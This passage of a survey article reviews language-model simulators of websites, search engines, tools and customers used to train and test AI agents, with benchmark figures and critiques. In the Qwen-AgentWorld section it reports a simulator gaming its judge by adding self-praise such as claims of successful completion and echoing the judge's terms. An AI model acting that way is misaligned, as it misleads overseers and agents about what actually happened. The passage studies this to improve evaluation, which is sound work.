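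They tested the agents on MiniWob++, a set of small exercises on web pages, and on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other websites. The success rate of an agent with eight billion parameters rose from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWob++ and from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena. An agent with 14 billion parameters improved from 54.9% to 63.2% on MiniWob++ and from 15.1% to 24.3% on WebArena, close to GPT-4o's 64.3% and 26.6%. The smaller agent improved much more on the forum, from 5.0% to 23.3%, than on the shopping sites, from 17.1% to 20.7%. These gains are measured against the same models before training, so they show that the simulated data helped, but not whether the same number of real trajectories would have helped more.

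Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is too optimistic and tends to produce whatever outcome suits the agent's action. The way they filtered the training data may be partly to blame, although they don't test this. They kept only successful attempts at assigned tasks, and they removed every step in which the page didn't visibly change. The second filter was meant to catch slow connections and failed page loads, but it also removed clicks that had no effect, which left the simulator few examples from which to learn that a click can fail.

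### Exploring first and naming the task afterwards

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, which required no model training. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to write each page in three steps. The model first predicts the page in a phrase, such as "a search results page for the keyword sneakers". It then drafts the content in unformatted prose, and finally converts the draft into an accessibility tree with coordinates for every element.

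The coordinates let ordinary code handle scrolling. The full page is the state, and the observation contains only the elements whose boxes overlap the visible part of the screen:

o = {e ∈ s : box(e) ∩ V ≠ ∅}

Here s is the page, e is an element and V is the visible area. When the agent scrolls, the code moves V but doesn't change s, so the model can't drop content that was further down the page.

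The agent that explores these pages is also GPT-4o-mini, and it starts without a task. It proposes a small goal that suits the page, such as opening the account page, and once that is done it proposes another, such as checking the order history. It stops when it judges that the steps together accomplish something a user might want. A model then summarises the steps, turns the summary into a user's instruction and rewrites the agent's reasoning to match. Because the instruction is written after the steps, it describes something the agent has already been able to do on the simulated site.

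Training on these trajectories raised Llama-3-8B's success on WebArena from 2.34% to 6.28%. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's success from 0% to 8.6%. When the simulator could also consult a small collection of real pages from the test environments, the scores were 6.40% and 12.9%. (The WebArena scores are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues. GPT-4o scores 13.1% in one paper and 26.6% in the other, so the two teams must have run the test differently.)

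When the model wrote each simulated page in one step instead of three, with the real pages available, the scores fell to 4.06% and 9.1%. Wang, Yin and colleagues found that the pages had also become more alike. Without the small goals, the agent kept clicking the same one or two elements, and the scores fell to 1.72% and 5.2%.

Surprisingly, agents trained on a similar number of trajectories, collected with the same procedure in the benchmarks' own environments, scored lower than those trained with the simulator, at 4.31% on WebArena and 4.7% on AndroidWorld. They explain that real sites limit exploration, because a search for a product that the shop doesn't sell returns nothing and account pages require a login. The simulator always returns something, which helps when collecting varied examples of success, but Xiao and colleagues list the same behaviour as a flaw. The differences are also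 small in absolute terms. Agents trained with the simulator completed about 51 tasks on WebArena, compared with 35 for those trained in the real environment, and about ten on AndroidWorld, compared with about five.

### Searching over simulated pages

A simulated site also lets an agent return to an earlier page and try something else, even after an action that a real shopping site couldn't undo. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a tree of possible visits to a website. From each page, an agent proposes at least three different actions. A simulator trained on pages from WebArena writes the page that would follow each action, and GPT-4 scores how far that page advances the task.

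The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which programs for playing Go also use. It decides which branch to extend by computing a score for each page:

U = v + ε√(ln N / n)

Here v is the page's value so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of times the search has visited the page before it, and ε sets how much the search favours pages it has visited less. If opening the help page looked unpromising but the search has tried it only once, the second term can still lead the search to try it again. The search uses the values of later pages to update the values of the pages that led to them.

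Different branches often reach the same web address, so Gao and colleagues store the first version of each page and reuse it whenever the address comes up again. This saves work and keeps facts consistent. But if the lookup uses only the address, a stored page can be out of date, like the stored replies of Lyu and colleagues. The page could also show an order as cancelled in a branch where the agent never cancelled it.

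The finished tree provides training examples that follow a successful path from start to finish, and others that take a wrong turn, go back and then take the right one. Agents trained only on the successful paths completed 5.97% of the test tasks, and adding the examples with wrong turns raised this to 9.70%.

The test was WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The results for the trained agents leave out the map tasks, and the percentages correspond to the other 134. Gao and colleagues' headline result is that an agent trained on about 4,000 simulated trajectories succeeded on 14.93% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 11.19% for one trained on the 7,400 real trajectories of an earlier project, OS-Genesis. But their agent had also received a warm-up of about 15,000 exercises in describing pages, explaining what elements do and predicting what an action changes. When they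 gave the other agents the same warm-up, the advantage disappeared:

| Training trajectories | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| WebSynthesis, about 4,000 from simulated pages | 9.70% | 14.93% |
| OS-Genesis, 7,400 from real pages | 11.19% | 14.93% |
| AgentTrek, 20,000 based on web tutorials | 9.70% | 11.94% |

With the warm-up, the simulated and real trajectories each led to 20 completed tasks. The simulated set was about half the size, so it may still be more efficient. But the paper's claim that simulated data beats real data depends on the warm-up.

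### A search engine that already has the answer

A search engine is harder to simulate than a shop in one respect, because its results are supposed to be true. In ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues deal with this as Ren and colleagues did with GTM, by giving the simulator the answer. They tell the model that it is the Google search engine and ask it for five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt includes the agent's query, the question the agent is trying to answer, the correct answer, and the word "useful" or "noisy", which specifies whether the documents should help.

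A model needs some training before that one word has a reliable effect. Sun and colleagues had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and saved the queries and documents. A model then judged whether each document contained enough information to answer its query. The team fine-tuned the simulator to write either kind of document on request.

In one example, the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. The noisy documents mention prize money and time gaps but never name the runner-up, Tom Dumoulin. One of the useful documents correctly puts him second, but it puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The simulator had the answer but made up the facts around it, and nothing in training penalises this as long as the agent's final answer is right.

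Early in training, nearly all the documents are useful, so that the agent can learn how to issue a query and read the results. The share of noisy ones then rises. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

p = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)(4^(i/m) − 1)/3

where p₀ is the starting probability and p₁ the final one. For an agent with seven billion parameters, Sun and colleagues set these to 0 and 0.75. The probability is then 0.25 halfway through training and about 0.46 after three quarters of it, so most of the increase comes late.

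In testing, every agent used real Google searches to answer seven sets of questions. An agent with three billion parameters averaged 8.8% before training and 32.8% after training with Google. After training with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, it averaged 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5%. Training with a 14-billion-parameter simulator that had the prompt but no fine-tuning gave 31.5%. A training run used about 64,000 queries, which would cost $587 with Google, or $18 to $71 in processor rental with the simulators.

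The largest simulator had a small lead over Google, but this doesn't make it a better search engine, because the simulator already had the answer. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the rising difficulty, because the average fell to 32.6% when they fixed the probability of noise at 0.5. But the normal schedule for this agent raises that probability only from 0 to 0.25, so about 10% of results over the whole run are noise. Fixing the probability at 0.5 therefore changed the amount of noise as well as its timing, and the agent may have done worse because half of its searches were useless.

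### One simulator for seven kinds of environment

The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers web pages, Android screens, desktop computers, search, command-line terminals, software projects and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to services. The Qwen team collected more than ten million trajectories from its own test machines, public recordings of terminal sessions and tool use, and agents it had run for other purposes. It converted them all to a single format that alternates actions and observations.

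The first of three training stages continues the model's original training, called pretraining, on these trajectories and on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. The texts are included because a simulated hospital system, for example, also has to get the medicine right. Many responses only repeat the request, so a program compares the words in each request and response and ignores 90% to 95% of the tokens in responses that add little. This makes sense for a tool that echoes its input, but it could discard most of the training signal from an important word, such as "cancelled" in a shop's confirmation that may otherwise only repeat the order number and the reason.

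In the second stage, the model learns to reason about an action's effect before it writes the observation. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples. A judge picked the best attempt for each example and rejected it if it was too weak, which left 7,094 examples for training.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 92,308 examples. The simulator predicts one observation, and a judge gives it one to five points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The judge's score is five times the average, for a maximum of 25. Some examples also come with a program that checks a definite fact and awards either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

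If the ratio works as a simple weighting, an observation that fails the program's check loses only 2.5 points out of 25. The simulator could offset that by raising the judge's average mark by a little over half a point out of five. The judge therefore has far more influence than the check, and the simulator is rewarded for learning anything that raises the judge's marks.

The team had tried simpler rewards. In one, a judge saw the real observation and chose whether the new prediction or one from the untrained model was closer to it. Training was slow because the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In another, the judge had to say whether an observation could have come from a real environment, and training barely progressed. Even a prediction identical to the real response could be rejected, because the judge had no basis for telling the two apart.

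The full recipe raised the larger model's average on the team's own benchmark from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, and agents trained inside the simulator later improved on some real tasks. Reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone also improved predictions for software projects, search and tools. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that the model learned how environments behave in general. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

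### Praise that raised the score

The team found that the simulator learned to exploit the judge during reinforcement learning. It began adding praise for its own work to the observations, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its score without making the simulation more accurate.

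The team responded with three measures. The first is the program's check, which flattering words can't affect. The second is to sort the parts of an observation before scoring them. Anything with one correct value, such as the contents of a file, has to match exactly, so praise in its place gets no credit. Details that nobody could predict, such as a process number, only have to look plausible. The third is to give the judge only the text inside the tags that mark the predicted observation, and not the simulator's reasoning.

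The second measure seems the most useful against the phrases the team quotes. The third stops the simulator from praising itself in its reasoning, but those phrases were in the observation, which the judge still has to read. The first applies only to examples that come with a checking program, and even there it makes up only a small share of the reward. The team says the combined reward trains stably, but its account of the measures doesn't include how often the praise appeared before and after them.

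Any remaining praise could mislead an agent as well as a judge, because an agent told that an operation succeeded has little reason to check.

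## How is a simulated user built, and how does it differ from a person?

A single message from a user simulator is hard to call wrong unless it contradicts the simulator's instructions. Two people who want to cancel the same order will word the request differently, offer different facts and lose patience at different points. Researchers can check a simulated refund against the shop's records, but they have no record of what a shopper would have typed next. The only other test is to compare many simulated conversations with many real ones, which researchers did not do on a large scale until 2026.

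### A script that the agent can't see

Each task in τ-bench starts with an instruction that only the user simulator receives. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

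The simulator sees this instruction and the conversation so far. It doesn't see the agent's tool calls, so like a real customer it knows only what the agent tells it. Once the customer's goal is met, the simulator writes a stop marker, and ordinary code computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is correct, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. In this task, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64.

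This scoring works only if the instruction leads to a single outcome. If it didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each attempt, and a competent agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft instruction, read the conversations and removed ambiguities, with more than 40 trials for each retail task. The resulting customers are unusually decisive, because their instructions settle every choice that affects the outcome.

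Simulated users also can't change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulator is allowed to stop only when its goal is satisfied, so its willingness to go through with the request is fixed in advance. Its instructions can include a refusal, but someone has to plan it beforehand. In one retail task, the customer wants to cancel an order only if the refund can go to a gift card.

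The simulator's wording varies between attempts, so repeating a task tests whether an agent succeeds consistently. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts would both succeed is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task was below 25%.

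### A customer with a phone

Simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have to operate a phone. The simulated customer has a mock phone, written in code, with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. In one task, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings, switch off airplane mode and reinsert the card. The attempt succeeds if the phone ends up connected.

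The simulator is prompted to reveal information gradually, never invent facts, and use a tool only when the agent asks. It has separate markers for ending the conversation, for a transfer to another agent, and for a situation its instructions don't cover.

The agents did worse when they had to guide the simulated customer than when they controlled the phone themselves. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

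Barres and colleagues also had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulator. They found at least one in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telephone ones. The mistake made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telephone ones. At that rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one retail task in eight. The team attributes the lower rate in the telephone tasks to the mock phone, since a simulated customer who can read the signal strength from a tool has less to make up. That seems likely, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

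These counts measure how well the simulator follows its instructions. A simulator could follow them perfectly and still sound nothing like a customer.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The team recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three separate groups of participants each completed the full set of tasks once, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

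Their summary measure, the User-Sim Index, averages six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer spreads out information, how the customer handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions to errors. Each combines several simple rates, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If the rate is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

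100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives it a score of about 48. A simulator that matched the human rate would score 100.

The fifth score is based on calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator is from its success rate with people. The team sorts the tasks into five bands of difficulty, finds the difference between the two rates in each band, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of tasks. An error of 0.1 means the rates differ by ten percentage points on average. The sixth score compares the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent with people's answers.

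The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0 on the index. The groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other, which is a more sensible target than 100.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
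| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 0.125 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 0.220 | 59.8 |

Style alone accounts for over 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. The style score includes habits that probably matter little to an agent, such as how often the customer types a dash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meanwhile, has one of the lowest indexes of all 31 models, but its calibration error is the same as that of another group of people. For someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed, it might be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1. (Calibration error is a forgiving measure, though, because mistakes on individual tasks can cancel out within a band.)

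Some differences in behaviour should matter to an agent. People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, while GPT-4o did so for 1.0%. Simulators also tend to give details early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight messages to GPT-4o's three, partly because the agent at first failed to find the account.

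With people as customers, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks. With most of the general-purpose simulators, it completed more, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by being cooperative and supplying information too readily. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effects of the two behaviors. Saying "please" probably doesn't save the agent work the way giving the order number at once does.

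The participants were also paid to play a part, with no real order at stake. Before the comparison, the team had GPT-5 grade how well each participant had followed the instructions, and discarded the conversations that failed. This is reasonable quality control, but it may have removed some of the most careless or impatient people, whom simulators fail to imitate. If so, the true gap is larger than the one measured.

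### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers often differed from the automatic reward. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward misses much of what users care about. That is partly true, but users can also misjudge whether the agent succeeded. A shopper whose agent promised a refund but never cancelled the order might well be satisfied, and the reward of 0 would still be right. Participants could see some of the agent's tool use on screen, but they would have had to read it closely to notice the missing cancellation.

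In some cases, the reward can also be correct when the mismatch runs the other way, with a reward of 1 for a conversation the participant marked as a failure. When the shop's policy forbids what the customer wants, the agent earns a reward of 1 for refusing. Participants could mark such an outcome as a failure due to policy, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way had a reward of 1. The reward does have gaps, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start. For example, an agent can earn it without asking the customer to confirm a return, although the policy requires this.

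A simulated customer's opinion can't replace either measure. On a three-level scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did. Its answers also showed much greater willingness to use the agent again, but it judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

### Which people?

The participants in that study all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators represent some groups better than others. They recruited about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, and each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

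The choice of simulator also affected the results in the same study. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nearly nine points could easily reverse the ranking of two agents on a leaderboard if their developers used different simulators.

The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent averaged 50% on the 18 tasks when the users were simulated.

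| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
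| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two groups grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest to 19 among the oldest. The overall difference remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect itself may not be the cause, because the groups also differed in race and may have differed in unmeasured ways. The differences between countries were not significant.

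Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each type and judged who was at fault. With people, the customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone caused 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend time on the agent's own mistakes and might never see how it handles a customer who misreads a question.

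### How much of the gap is chance?

One result seems to contradict the idea of an "easy mode". On the three hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance on very hard tasks.

At least part of this gap comes from how they chose the tasks. They ran every task five times with a simulated user, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and picked three from each level. They then used the same five runs to calculate the simulated success rate. But an agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The "0 out of 5" level therefore probably includes tasks that the agent can sometimes do, and its success rate would rise if they ran the same simulator again, because of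 regression to the mean.

How much chance explains depends on how the tasks' true success rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task with s successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (s + 1)/7. For the hardest level, where s is 0, that is 14%. An even spread implies an average of 50%, but GPT-4o averaged about 68% on the full set of retail tasks. Distributions with roughly that average can give an expected rate for the hardest level of about 11% to 25%. So chance could explain between a third and four fifths of the 30.8 points. Some real effect may well remain, but three tasks are too few to measure it.

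Chance explains much less of the opposite error on moderately difficult tasks. The agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. An even spread of true success rates would predict 57%, so regression to the mean accounts for about 3 points of the 21-point gap. This level also contains only three tasks, but the result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding on all 165 tasks.

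The same problem affects a follow-up experiment. The team told the simulator to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, and 11 of them moved to a different difficulty level. The team concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if true success rates were evenly spread, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with the same prompt.

None of this affects the comparison between dialects, because every group worked from the same pool of tasks. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by sorting tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, so one simulator's luck hardly matters.

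### Models trained to be the customer

Most user simulators are assistant models playing the part of a user. Developers train models such as GPT-4o to be helpful, and these models can keep acting like assistants when they play users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) set up conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in that role in only 39% of the conversations and tried to answer the question itself in the rest.

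Their alternative, UserLM, was trained on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict each of the person's messages. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each person wanted, without the details, and UserLM learned to follow such a summary. It also learned to write an end marker where the person had stopped replying. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

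The largest version, with eight billion parameters, stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. On a scale where 100 means ending every conversation exactly when the real person did, it scored 63.5, while the prompted assistants scored between 1 and 15. Bigger assistants were no better at playing users. GPT-4o beat its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on only two of the six tests.

GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't have people work through the same problems for comparison. UserLM also added requirements that weren't in the original problem, such as a particular function name or a ban on a standard command, in 43.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do this too, but here it means that the assistant was sometimes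 solving a different problem from the one in the test. The researchers also had to add rules to suppress errors that they attributed to UserLM's small size.

On τ-bench, UserLM's index was only 62.0. Three other models trained to imitate users or people scored 67.2, 59.8 and 46.9, and agents succeeded less often with all four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following rather than realism. The τ-bench customer has to remember an order number, several conditional preferences and what to do if the first choice isn't available. UserLM was trained on summaries that deliberately left out such details, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

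Size doesn't fully explain the scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about as many parameters, scored 69.5, higher than any of the four. HumanLike-7B, a version of that same model trained further to sound human, scored almost ten points lower. The extra training seems to have weakened its ability to follow a complicated script.

This also means that a low success rate doesn't prove that the simulated customer is realistic. For example, a simulator that fails to provide its own order number makes the agent's task harder without improving the test.

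### Customers who don't cooperate

A simpler approach is to describe a more human customer in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Based on what they had learned from their participants, they instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

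| Behaviour | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give details, but the simulator expressed too much uncertainty and no frustration. Part of the fall in the index is an artefact of how it scores rare behaviour. A drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score for that behaviour from 100 to 70, although the difference is less than one message in a hundred. The increase in calibration error is more troubling because it concerns how often the agent succeeds. However, the test covered only one prompt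 and one model.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, split the job between several models instead. One writes an ordinary, cooperative message, and others change it to imitate one of four kinds of difficult customer. The first kind asks for services that the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. The second wanders off the subject and complains if the agent ignores the digression. The third gets angry when the agent fails or takes too long, and becomes more likely to do so with each failure or delay. The fourth sends fragments such as "Book train, 2", or presses send in the middle of a sentence.

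Another model tracks which facts the simulated customer has revealed and makes sure they all come out eventually. Without this check, an agent could fail just because it lacked information. The check also makes simulated customers more cooperative than some real ones, who never find their order number.

Digressions lowered success the most, by 29.1% on average relative to cooperative customers. On τ-bench, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 45.5% to 39.5%. Anger barely affected that model, but other models apologised so much that they ran out of steps. When the team only described the difficult behaviour in a prompt, agents usually did better than with the full system. On restaurant, hotel and travel bookings, a customer who was both impatient and terse cut GPT-4.1-mini's success from 93.5% to 92.4% with the prompt alone, and from 92.7% to 80.1% with the full system.

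Practice helped. Shim and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter agent only on conversations with cooperative customers. It then completed 91.6% of bookings for such customers, but 61.2% for those who asked for unavailable services and 73.0% for those who wrote in fragments. With all four kinds of difficult customer in the training data, the last two figures rose to 85.7% and 78.4%, and success with cooperative customers didn't suffer. But the difficult customers in the test came from the same simulator as those in training, so the agent may have learned that simulator's habits as well as more general patience. (An agent can also learn to exploit a predictable simulated user, which a later section covers.)

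Nobody knows whether the four behaviours are as common among real customers as they are in these tests. The team derived them from marketing research and real chat logs, but deliberately turns each one on in the tests. The results therefore show where an agent is weak, but can't predict how often it will fail in use.

Language models can now simulate customers that human readers can't tell from real ones. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read retail conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They said yes for 80.0% of the real customers, 46.5% of those from the standard τ²-bench simulator, and 80.4% of those from a simulator with more varied personas. This tests how the messages read, which may not be enough. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) explains that every conversation can look realistic by itself while the whole set lacks the variety of real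 users. For example, a set of believable customers would still be an easy test for an agent if they all knew their order numbers.

### Where simulated users are still useful

Simulated users are imperfect, but without them developers would often not test an agent at all. In experiments by Barres and colleagues, a simulated customer cost about six cents per task, so a developer can run hundreds of tasks after every change to an agent. Tests with people would need new participants each time, and differences between the groups would make it harder to tell whether the agent had improved. Simulated users are also good at exposing some problems. If an agent can't handle a simulated customer who is polite and has every detail ready, developers have little need to pay people to confirm the problem.

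Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. Developers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. Testing with people would also help with the lower success rates of AAVE speakers, provided the participants are varied enough.

The ranking matters most to anyone choosing between agents, because a simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score still puts the best agent first. The evidence on rankings is also the weakest. The two studies with people each tested only one agent with them, so neither can show whether simulated and real customers would rank several agents in the same order. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated customers.

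*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested simulated users with deliberate flaws. One flaw was to give more favourable feedback to a chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of tests for user simulators detected it.

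## How often are simulated responses wrong?

Current models almost always predict correctly that the state stays the same when an action changes nothing, such as looking up an order, but they usually get at least one record wrong when an action should change several at once. A simulator's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of actions tested. Published rates also depend on how strictly researchers compare simulated responses with real ones.

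### Three kinds of error

A simulator can invent facts. In one test from *EnvSimBench*, an agent submits three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real tool stores all three. Simulating the tool, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected the sightings for having invalid latitudes, although 38.75, 69.3 and 27.18 are all valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates sent within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. The prompt included the tool's code, which contains neither rule.

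*MCP-Persona* (2026) also attributes many wrongly handled calls to rules the simulator had invented. The paper tested a basic simulator of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, giving it the exact state before each of 50 recorded interactions, half of which had succeeded. The simulator scored 53.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected calls. If F1 here counts acceptance as the positive answer, a simulator that accepted every call would have scored 66.7%.

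A simulator can also contradict itself within one response. In the shop example, it might list the two cancelled items at prices that add up to $536.65 and then report a refund of $500. A reader can spot this without knowing anything about the real shop. The example of self-contradiction in *EnvSimBench* is really another invention, according to the paper's appendix. An agent asks for an analysis of Toyota's stock, and DeepSeek-V3.2 adds an analysis of Sony's. The reply and the predicted state both include two stocks, so they are consistent with each other.

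State drift, the loss or corruption of earlier changes, takes several steps to appear. For example, a simulator might report at step four that an order is cancelled, then report at step nine that it is pending. *EnvSimBench* can't measure drift, because it supplies the full current state with every question. Its closest example is arguably more worrying, because the simulator ignored a correct record of the state. The supplied state listed a task as "in progress", but when the agent marked it as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error on the grounds that the task was "already completed".

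### Early results from text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, made the first systematic measurement of how accurately a language model simulates an environment. Using 31 text games, they gave GPT-4 the complete current state, the player's action and the game's rules, and asked it to predict the next state. On steps that changed the state, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time.

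GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the changes an action caused directly, but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed from them. For example, turning on a tap directly changes the tap's state to on, and a cup in the sink then starts to fill. GPT-4's errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or some science, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture.

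Four of the researchers also tried the task on the five games that GPT-4 found hardest. They averaged 80%, so even people who had designed the test got one answer in five wrong. GPT-4 scored 49%, mostly because the team had picked examples so that it would fail about half of them.

A year later, *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers, then received rewards for correct predictions.

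| Simulator | Correct when nothing changed | Correct when something changed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

(GPT-4's score on changes is lower here than 59.9% because this comparison uses a version of the test in which it lists only what changed.)

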